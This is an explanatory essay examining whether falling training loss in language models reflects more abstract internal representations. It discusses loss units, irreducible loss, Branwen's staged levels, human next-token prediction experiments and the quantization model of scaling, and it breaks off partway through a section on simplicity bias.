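# Whether lower training loss means more abstract representations in language models

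## What training loss measures and what "more abstract" can mean

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the text that actually follows. Some writers hold that a model first learns how often letters and words occur, then grammar, then meaning and reasoning, so a falling loss indicates increasingly abstract representations inside the network. The essayist Gwern Branwen's list of levels is a well-known version of this staged account. Whether the account is true depends on what the loss measures and on which measurable properties count as abstraction.

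### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens, three of them pieces of "preposterous". A model generally has a vocabulary of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens.

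At every position in a text the model outputs one probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability that went to the token that really came next. It is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability and $T$ is the number of predictions. With base-2 logarithms, a token given probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, a token given 1/8 adds 3 bits, and a token given 1 adds nothing. After each batch of text, gradient descent moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average. The formula has no separate term for grammar or meaning, so training can encourage them only through prediction.

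A toy case makes this concrete. Take a text with only two symbols, A and B. Each makes up half of the text, and the next symbol differs from the present one 90% of the time. A model that uses only the frequencies gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 at every step, and its loss is 1 bit per symbol. A model that uses pairs gives 0.9 to a change and 0.1 to a repeat, and its loss is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

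The frequency model's probabilities are correct in the sense that whatever it gives 50% turns up half the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the same point about real text, where a model that always outputs the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated but misses all the information in the context. In the toy case, the frequency model misses the 0.53 bits of information that the present symbol carries about the next one.

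A model can also find the right pattern but have a higher loss because it is overconfident. If it gives a change a probability of 0.99 instead of the correct 0.9, its loss is about 0.68 bits. Loss therefore depends on both which regularities a model uses and how well it sets its probabilities. The second factor seems to have a small effect in practice. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the probabilities of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%, although better corrections might have reduced it further.

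English shows the same pattern as the toy text, with larger numbers. In a University of Edinburgh lecture, Lascarides works through the sentence "I spent three years before the mast". A unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, needs about 11 bits per word, while a bigram model, which also uses the previous word, needs about 6. These are code lengths, so an optimal code built on the bigram model would store the seven words in about 42 bits, compared with 77 for the unigram model and 168 in plain ASCII.

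### Bits, nats and perplexity

Papers report the same loss in several units. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* explains that machine-learning software uses the natural logarithm because it is faster to compute. This gives the loss in nats, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, or *e* raised to the loss in nats. One can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8. In the two-symbol text, the frequency model has a perplexity of 2 and the pair model about 1.38.

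Dividing bits per token by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found an average of 4.79 characters per token for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on a large corpus of web pages. At that average, a loss of 2.5 nats per token is 3.61 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per character. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo's 100,278 tokens would start at a loss of 11.5 nats per token.

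The conversion matters because tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so per-token figures from two models are not directly comparable, as *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* points out. Loss also depends on the text. Scheibner and colleagues ran the same OLMo weights on web pages, Wikipedia and poetry, and the loss was clearly highest on poetry. A statement such as "grammar appears at a loss of 3" therefore has no meaning without a named tokenizer and test text.

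### Training loss and held-out loss

Training loss is measured on the text a model learns from, and held-out loss on text the developers set aside. The two agree if the model trains on each text about once, because every batch is then new to it when the loss is computed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) relies on this when it treats smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss. Its model, Chinchilla, still trained on some text more than once, averaging 1.24 passes over its web-page text and 3.4 over Wikipedia.

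Repeating training data a few times barely raises held-out loss. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its held-out loss ended only 0.5% above that of a model that made one pass over 178 billion. Further repetition helped very little after about 16 passes, and in some runs with 44 passes the held-out loss fell and then rose. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), held-out loss similarly fell throughout training with 4 repetitions, but with 128, the runs that relied most on next-token prediction overfitted.

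Training loss and held-out loss diverge drastically when the corpus is small. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a 336-million-parameter model trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached its best held-out loss, 4.89 nats, after about five passes. By the thirty-second pass, its held-out loss had risen to 7.61. A model in that position is memorising, and its training loss can keep falling while its predictions on new text get worse.

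Even held-out loss is an imperfect guide to a model's skill. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which studies models that fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, reports that test scores usually start to fall long after held-out loss begins to rise. The staged account makes the most sense for held-out loss, or for training loss when the model sees each text about once, so it is fair to judge the account in those cases.

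### The part no model can remove

In the two-symbol text, if only the last symbol helps predict the next one, no model can have an average loss below 0.47 bits. This minimum is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and any loss above it is reducible.

For real text nobody knows the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by training over 400 models and fitting the formula

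$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain with both unlimited. They got $E$ = 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They traced the difference mainly to an optimiser that had stopped too early.

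A deeper difficulty than curve fitting is that more context can only lower the uncertainty about what comes next, and it is not clear where the lowering stops. Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of English texts around 1950, thought the gain levelled off at about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues followed four language models out to roughly 10,000 characters of web text and saw no plateau. The decline was slow, but their results do not rule out that the uncertainty approaches zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for natural language converge extremely slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume a floor of 0.32 nats per byte and propagate a range of 0.26 to 0.33 through their results. Without a known floor, one cannot say what fraction of the possible reduction in loss a model has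 achieved, let alone translate that fraction into a level of abstraction.

### Representations, features, probes and checkpoints

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, usually 10 to 100, updates these vectors in turn, and the attention part of each layer mixes in information from other tokens in the context. As a result, "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call these intermediate vectors the model's representations.

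A feature is a direction in this internal activity that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or sitting inside a quotation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors, keeping the model's weights fixed, to predict a chosen property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the vectors carry that information, but the model may not use it.

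A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one moment in training. Researchers can see when a property appears by running the same test or probe on a series of checkpoints, and newer tools called crosscoders can follow a single feature from one checkpoint to the next. Developers usually shrink the training steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss by itself. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that an intermediate checkpoint therefore has a higher loss than a model trained on the same amount of text with a schedule planned for that amount. In nearly all work that compares checkpoints, some of the late fall in loss may come from the smaller steps rather than from a new kind of representation.

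### Five stand-ins for "abstract"

No instrument measures abstraction directly. Researchers use substitutes, and the substitutes do not always agree.

The easiest sense of "more abstract" to quantify is the length of context that a model uses. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how this length grows with the amount of training data. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a training set of $P$ tokens, chance fluctuations are about $P^{-1/2}$ in size, and a model can use only correlations larger than these. Setting the two equal gives a usable context of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$ tokens. If the uncertainty about the next token, given $n$ tokens of context, approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$, the reducible loss falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.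 Models trained on short children's-style stories and on Wikipedia articles followed this prediction closely. The derivation assumes that a model makes good use of short contexts well before long ones become usable, and the fit is some evidence that it does. Scheibner and colleagues saw something similar within a single training run, where the loss at short contexts soon came near its final value and the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly.

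But a model can use long context without much abstraction. Predicting a surname that recurs after 2,000 words, for example, takes a long memory but hardly any abstraction. Scheibner and colleagues also suggest that long context may help because it identifies a text's overall character more and more precisely, as simply counting how often each word occurs might. Their models differed noticeably below 100 characters, where spelling and grammar should matter most, although three of them agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. They conclude that a model can compress long texts well while missing some of that local structure.

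Depth in a grammar tree is closer to what linguists mean by "abstract". In "the girl who had three dogs plays", the verb agrees with "girl" rather than the nearer "dogs", because "who had three dogs" is a unit nested inside the subject. The higher a unit is in the tree, the more abstract it is. This measure is exact for artificial languages, whose trees the experimenter wrote, but for natural text it depends on a linguist's analysis.

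Other researchers judge abstraction by how skills depend on each other. Adding three-digit numbers requires adding single digits and carrying, so it counts as more abstract than either of those skills. This approach is weak because someone has to decide beforehand what the component skills are, and a network may solve the task in a different way.

"More abstract" can also mean more general across surface forms. A plural rule that covers any noun is more abstract than a habit that covers only "dog" and "cat". Chang and Bergen report that many apparent syntactic rules in language models may rest largely on memorised examples and depend on the particular words involved. A model could therefore pass a grammar test without having the general rule, a failure that the other senses of "more abstract" can miss.

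The last of the five is rated complexity. A person or a second language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and scores how complex the underlying idea seems. This is the closest of the five to the everyday meaning of "abstract", but it also depends the most on the rater's habits.

All of these concern change over training, which is different from abstraction across the layers of a finished model. The lower layers of a trained network might respond to spelling and the higher ones to topic. That pattern describes how one set of weights processes a token, but it does not show that the spelling features formed first, because gradient descent adjusts all the layers at every step.

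### Three claims in one

The staged account contains three separate claims. The order claim is that models learn less abstract things before more abstract ones. The loss claim is that we can infer from a model's loss which level of abstraction it has reached. The stage claim is that models move up these levels in distinct periods rather than continuously.

Each of these claims could hold without the others. If every model learned word frequencies before grammar and grammar before meaning, but large models did so at a different loss from small ones, the order claim would be true and the loss claim false. If grammar and meaning improved together in a fixed proportion, we could infer from the loss how much of both a model had learned, though neither came first. And learning might happen in sudden jumps whose order had nothing to do with abstraction.

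There is some reason to treat the claim about loss separately. Chang and Bergen report that lower perplexity goes with better syntax across models of different sizes, but that the relationship is not clear among models of the same size. Average loss can also hide improvements on rare tokens. If a model saves 5 bits on a kind of token that occurs once in 10,000, its loss falls by 0.0005 bits, which would be too small to see on most training curves, whatever skill produced the improvement.

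The stage claim also has a measurement problem, which Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* illustrates. If a task needs 1,000 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task in about 37% of attempts. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds in about 90%. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore show a leap when accuracy per step has improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

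## The view that falling loss means rising abstraction

Gwern Branwen's list of levels comes from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. To explain this ability, Branwen argues that human writing depends on logic, causality and knowledge of the world, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting it must eventually learn them. In his account, the model learns the easy regularities first and can then improve only by learning the hard ones.

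### Branwen's levels

Branwen describes the rise in abstraction in terms of bits per character. His figures come from watching char-RNNs, small networks that predict text one character at a time, and he says the figures are illustrative, not exact.

An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible values of a byte, so its loss is 8 bits per character. It soon learns that *e* is more common than *z* and that a space appears about every five characters. This quickly lowers the loss to about 5 bits, but the output is still gibberish.

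The model next learns which strings of letters are words, so it can often finish a word from its first half. It also learns punctuation, plurals and possessives. This stage takes longer because there are many thousands of words and each appears only occasionally. The loss falls to 3 or 4 bits.

Once a model can spell, it has little left to gain within words, so further progress has to come from the relations between them. For example, nautical terms cluster in sea stories. "Washington" is more likely than usual after "Jefferson", so the model should put some probability on a *W* and, if a *W* comes, nearly all its probability on "ashington". Learning associations like these, which ignore word order, lowers the loss to just under 3 bits.

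At a loss of about 2 bits, words such as "after" begin to help with prediction, and the output starts to make sense. For example, the model may write "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it sometimes produces the reverse. Branwen thinks that n-gram models, which predict from counts of short runs of text, start to fall behind at about this level. They can memorise longer and longer pieces of their training text, but they cannot reliably close a bracket or a quotation.

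Between 1 and 2 bits, the model learns to keep its pronouns consistent and to imitate genres, and its passages sound human for a few sentences. Over longer stretches it makes errors, such as treating a living character as dead ten sentences later. Branwen estimates that people can get close to 0.7 bits and that the remaining gap is more than 0.4 bits. He places causality, common sense and the ability to follow other people's schemes in that gap.

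He explains this order mostly by how often each regularity appears. Every character is evidence about letter frequencies, while a particular word may not occur in a dozen samples. In his account, abstract regularities come late because each helps predict only a few stretches of text.

### "The last bits are deepest"

Branwen's example of a late gain is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that cannot connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she" at even odds, so its loss on that choice is 1 bit, compared with almost zero for a model that can. The sentence has 73 characters, so the skill lowers the loss by 1/73, or about 0.014, bits per character. The reduction stays below 0.02 as long as such choices come up less than once in 50 characters.

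Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the loss. Contradictions about who is alive add even less to the average loss, which Branwen puts at under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. This is what he means by "the last bits are deepest". Early in training, a drop of 3 bits gets a model no further than letter frequencies, while near the end, a drop of a hundredth of a bit may reflect an ability that people consider basic to understanding. He compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone handles everyday actions equally well, and people differ mainly in rare choices with lasting consequences, so a small average improvement can matter a great deal if it improves those choices.

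A network could also lower its loss by memorising, and Branwen explains why it would eventually stop relying on that. He thinks of a large network as holding many smaller candidate models. The ones that memorise or use superficial cues are the quickest to learn. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, so memorising is more efficient at first. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store. After enough examples, the simplest candidate that predicts them all is the general procedure, and the network may switch to it fairly suddenly.

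In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI considered a related worry, that a lower loss might come only from modelling "spurious details" of the training text. Across the tests they used, models with lower loss generally did better. On LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires the context of the whole paragraph, GPT-3 got 76% right without seeing any examples, 8 points above the previous record.

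This is good evidence that a lower loss brings useful abilities, but it does not show that those abilities are abstract. Scores on the TriviaQA quiz also rose smoothly with model size, and Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply absorb more knowledge. Learning more quiz answers lowers a model's loss without moving it up Branwen's levels.

### Prediction as compression

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the arguments about larger models as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer starts from the fact that the loss is also a code length, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. The most efficient way to compress a physics textbook, the Believer argues, is to understand the physics, because someone who does can predict how an argument will end and so has less to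 record. Predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* likewise takes a grasp of the gene-centred view of evolution. The Believer concludes that gradient descent will find such understanding because it looks for the most efficient compression. The Believer also says that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they extract a structure common to both.

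The Skeptic replies that compressing is part of intelligence but that the compressed result is not itself intelligent. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing the theory did not make him more so. Plato was no less intelligent than a modern person who has learned some biology. In a language model, gradient descent does the compressing, so a low loss is little evidence of whether the model itself could compress something new.

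That objection is serious if the question is how intelligent a model is. It matters much less for the staged account, because the Skeptic grants that the model contains the compressed result. If the weights hold the principles of a physics textbook in compact form, they hold something abstract, regardless of what compressed them.

The weaker step is the Believer's premise about gradient descent. The loss at a checkpoint measures the bits needed to encode the text, but leaves out the size of the model. A network that has memorised a passage word for word therefore has at least as low a loss on it as a network that could work the passage out. Branwen answers that a network eventually runs out of room to memorise. That is plausible for sums, since there are endlessly many, but much less so for birthplaces, which no general rule predicts.

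### What an intermediate loss leaves open

Branwen writes that ideal prediction requires true understanding. Patel himself similarly thinks that a model at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour. Both statements are about a predictor at the irreducible loss, which must use every regularity in the text, including the abstract ones. If a model's loss is 0.1 bits higher, we cannot tell from the loss which regularities it has missed, just as we cannot tell from a mark of 80% which exam questions a student got wrong.

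Memorised facts can lower loss by the same 0.02 bits per character as correctly predicted pronouns. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, discuss the unfinished sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which continues with "Tupelo". Suppose a model without this fact gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits, and a model with the fact gives it 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. The fact lowers the loss by about 9 bits, as much as nine correct pronouns. On a page of 1,000 characters, a reduction of 0.02 bits per character comes to 20 bits, which could come from twenty correct pronouns or from two facts like this one plus two pronouns.

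Branwen himself worried that a model might "spend all its time trying to improve the surface-level modeling", learning more and more facts without reaching higher levels of abstraction. He also considered that there might be too little text in the world to reward reasoning, or that abstraction might need a different kind of network. He says the theoretical argument never convinced him and felt like a magic trick. GPT-3 changed his mind, so his confidence rests on what one model could do rather than on information theory.

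He is also cautious about what can be inferred from the loss. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively which abilities would appear at which point, and the standard test scores were little help in judging what GPT-3 could write. In the essay, he therefore commits firmly to the order claim but only to a loose form of the loss claim, that late improvements matter more than their size suggests.

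### Lower loss as greater reliability

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, explains the benefits of a lower loss without assuming that representations become more abstract. He compares language models to chip factories, where small failure rates multiply over hundreds or thousands of steps, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. On this view, a larger model mostly does what a smaller one did but makes fewer mistakes, such as getting stuck repeating itself. Lambert thinks that apparently new abilities are often gains in robustness rather than raw intelligence, since a better prompt can bring out skills that people assumed a model lacked.

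The comparison treats all steps as equally difficult and all errors as independent. One reader of the article pointed out that a 1% error rate could also arise because 1% of the steps are much harder than the rest, or because all the failures happen where the model needs one particular capability it lacks. In either case the model might have to learn something new to become more reliable, and Lambert's explanation would then be compatible with Branwen's.

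The two explanations imply different patterns in where loss falls. If a model is only becoming more reliable, its loss should fall a little on many kinds of token. If it has acquired a new level of abstraction, its loss should fall most on the tokens that require that abstraction, such as Janelle's pronoun. Both patterns can produce the same average loss. Lambert suspects that the differences between larger and smaller models are too hard to measure, which leaves only "intuition and analogy".

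### GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the same units

Branwen also compared two real models. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. However, the two numbers appear to be in different units.

For GPT-2, he read a perplexity of about 10 off a chart and took the base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.3 bits. For GPT-3, he used a formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to their models:

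$$L = 2.57\, C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, about 3,640 for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues present their curve as a continuation of the one that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found for smaller models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which defines loss in nats.

Kaplan and colleagues also give a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, $L(N) = (8.8\times10^{13}/N)^{0.076}$, which can be used to check this. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, it gives 2.30 nats, or a perplexity of 10, which matches Branwen's reading of the chart. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, it gives 1.60 nats, fairly close to 1.73. If the 1.73 were in bits, GPT-3's loss would be only 1.20 nats, far below the trend, but Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it.

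| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 | 0.60 |

In matching units, the loss fell by about a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This leaves Branwen's larger point intact and may strengthen it, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss. But he also calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, and he treated this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It would be slightly larger in proportion, a fall of 28% compared with 25%.

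The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with Branwen's levels. Kaplan and colleagues' training text had 96 gigabytes and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. By this rough conversion, GPT-2 had a loss of 0.79 bits per character and GPT-3 had 0.60. Published measurements agree fairly well. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, lists GPT-3 at 0.624 bits per byte on a collection of web pages much like its training data, and at 0.802 on a collection of books. So GPT-3 was already around Branwen's human level of 0.7 bits, and GPT-2 was not far off. His levels may describe small character-level networks reasonably well, but they can't be used to place a larger model.

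### People and models on the same task

The human figure is also uncertain. Shannon's guessing experiments gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for English. Branwen notes that he found no human result for the kind of web text used to test GPT-2 and GPT-3. His best guess was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, in which case matching people would take about 2.2 million times as much compute.

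That guess rested partly on an estimate that people have a perplexity of 12 per word. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the estimate to its source and rejected it in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. The original researchers had asked people how human sentences looked, fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models, and extrapolated far beyond those models.

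In their first experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people read random web pages one token at a time and guess the next token, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

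Part of the gap arose because people do not know how a tokenizer splits words. When the researchers looked only at tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the tokens were more natural or because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better than people. They cite an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast, while GPT-2 predicted 36%.

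The second experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed participants two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that a small version of GPT-2 had produced, and asked how likely each was. Such comparisons are enough in principle, because a person's probability for the true token $y$ follows from how it compares with every token $x$ in the vocabulary:

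$$h(y\mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $h$ is the person's probability and $c$ is the context. Suppose there were only three tokens, and someone thought the true one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. The sum would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the probability would be 1/1.75, or about 0.57. With a real vocabulary, the researchers asked about only a few likely alternatives in each context and weighted the answers to account for the tokens they left out.

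People's loss was higher than that of the small GPT-2. This result is less certain than the first because there were only 120 contexts, participants had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People are also poor at giving calibrated probabilities, which raises their loss. Shlegeris and colleagues say that with enough practice some people might beat models with up to about a billion parameters, but they think it very unlikely that anyone could beat much larger ones.

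More recent work supports the same conclusion. People read unexpected words more slowly, so psychologists can compare reading times with a model's word probabilities. In early studies, models with lower loss matched human readers more closely. According to Oh and Linzen, this reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards, when researchers turned to larger models trained on more data. These models predict text much better than people do.

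Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. One analysis of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the gap grew with model size. Models also retain the text in their context almost perfectly, and can assign probabilities near 1 to a passage when it appears a second time. Some of their advantage involves grammar. People sometimes accept "the keys on the table is rusty" because "table" interferes with "keys", and models make this mistake much less often. Oh and Linzen suspect that better memory explains this too. Their evidence is mostly correlational, and a model can differ from human readers without having less abstract representations.

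The first write-up of the Redwood experiments, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, drew the related conclusion that much of the task is guessing sentence structure and word choice. Unlike a writer, who needs only one good continuation of a text, a model has to allow for every plausible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models can beat people at this task and still be poor at planning.

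All this undermines the use of human performance as the top level. Branwen asked how anyone could deny that a model truly understands if its loss fell below 0.7 bits. In 2020, GPT-3's loss was below that on some web text, and it predicted tokens far better than people. But Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored at best 79.3% on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, while people scored 95.6%. The test's makers had picked questions that models tend to get wrong, so this gap exaggerates the general difference, but it still shows that a model can have a lower loss than people and do worse on common sense.

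Branwen also asked a stricter version of the question, about a model that predicts as well as a person on every string of text. This version is much harder to dismiss, because such a model could not fail where a person would succeed by reasoning. But a low average loss cannot show that a model meets this standard, because the model may predict names, stock phrases and repeated passages so well that it beats people overall while doing worse than them on the few tokens that depend on reasoning.

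## The view that learning order follows frequency and ease

Branwen explained the order of his levels mostly by how often each regularity appears. If frequency and ease explain the whole order, a model first learns whatever helps most often and whatever gradient descent finds most easily, and abstract regularities come late only because they tend to be rare or hard to find. For much of ordinary text, this account gives the same order as the staged account.

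### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the clearest mathematical version of this view in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, a procedure such as addition or some other basic skill.

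Some quanta help with prediction more often than others. If we rank them by use, the $k$-th helps on a fraction $p_k$ of all tokens:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The positive number $\alpha$ sets how quickly use falls off with rank. The denominator is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that the loss on that token is $b$ before the model has learned the quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model that learns quanta in order of use and has reached number $n$ then has the loss

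$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The excess loss, $L_n - a$, therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$.

With $\alpha = 1$, the first quantum helps on 61% of tokens, the second on 15% and the tenth on 0.6%. About 5.8% of the initial excess loss is left after 10 quanta, and about 0.6% after 100. The model learns each quantum all at once, but the later ones reduce the loss so little that it seems to fall smoothly.

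The same ranking can also predict when a model learns each quantum during a single training run. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps a model needs to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to how often the quantum is useful. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth quantum is useful a hundredth as often as the first, so learning it would take a hundred times as many steps.

The derivation does not require any hierarchy among the quanta. One quantum might be the birthplace of a minor poet and another a principle for following arguments by analogy. If each helps on one token in a million and saves the same number of bits, the model learns both at about the same time, and each lowers the loss by the same amount. If the savings differ, both the timing and the drop in loss depend on frequency multiplied by saving. In the earlier examples, knowing Elvis Presley's birthplace saved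 about 9 bits and choosing the correct pronoun saved 1, so the birthplace would lower the loss about as much if it came up a ninth as often.

This challenges the loss claim as well as the order claim. If the theory were exactly right, we could work out from a model's loss how many quanta it had learned, but not how abstract they were.

### A test with equally hard puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 was on, and its position indicated the subtask. The other 100 held the data. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three data bits, and the network had to compute whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the most common subtask came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common.

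Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly and followed the predicted power law. All 500 subtasks are the same kind of puzzle and equally abstract, so differences in frequency alone can produce both an order of learning and a typical scaling curve.

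The researchers built the task to fit their assumptions, so their results show only that the mechanism can work. The results were noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data. They think the random starting weights may influence which subtasks a network learns.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

For real text, Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of the Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. These open models differ in size but were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as expected if a single quantum is responsible, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers call these tokens polygenic, a term from genetics, meaning that several quanta contribute to the prediction.

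They then tried to find the quanta. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change the weights to improve that prediction. If a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model, with 19 million parameters, predicted almost with certainty, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients.

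Many, but not all, of the resulting clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable common reason. Others seemed to follow a more abstract rule. In one cluster, for example, the model was continuing numerical sequences, and the tokens it predicted were different numbers.

If the theory holds, cluster sizes should follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues calculated an $\alpha$ of 0.083 from how loss fell with model size, which implies a slope of about −1.08 when cluster size is plotted against rank on logarithmic scales. They measured a slope of −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

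This agreement is weak support, because very different values of $\alpha$ would also have roughly matched the measured slope. The value 0.083 comes from a plain power law in the average loss. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose formula includes an irreducible loss, found an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. That would imply a slope of −1.34, which is slightly closer to the measured one. Yet to halve its excess loss, a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta if $\alpha$ is 0.083, but only about 8 times as many if it is 0.34.

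The clusters also come from a finished model, so their sizes cannot confirm the order in which it learned the skills. They indicate only how often the model uses each one.

Michaud and colleagues consider their theory's riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete. Language models typically seem to improve gradually, and it might be simpler to describe learning as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta. Michaud and colleagues also treat the quanta as independent, although they say a hierarchy of dependencies could make more sense. Such a hierarchy would support part of the staged account, because if a skill is useless without another, the model has to learn the other one first, however often the skill would help.

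### Why gradient descent finds some patterns sooner

Frequency cannot explain why a network learns one of two equally useful patterns first. Researchers who study simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions before complex ones, look for the explanation in how gradient descent works.

The easiest case to analyse is a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how such networks learn in 2014. A network with two layers can use a pattern only if both layers pass it on, so its response to the pattern is the product of two weights. If both weights start close to zero, each grows at a rate proportional to the other. The result is exponential growth:

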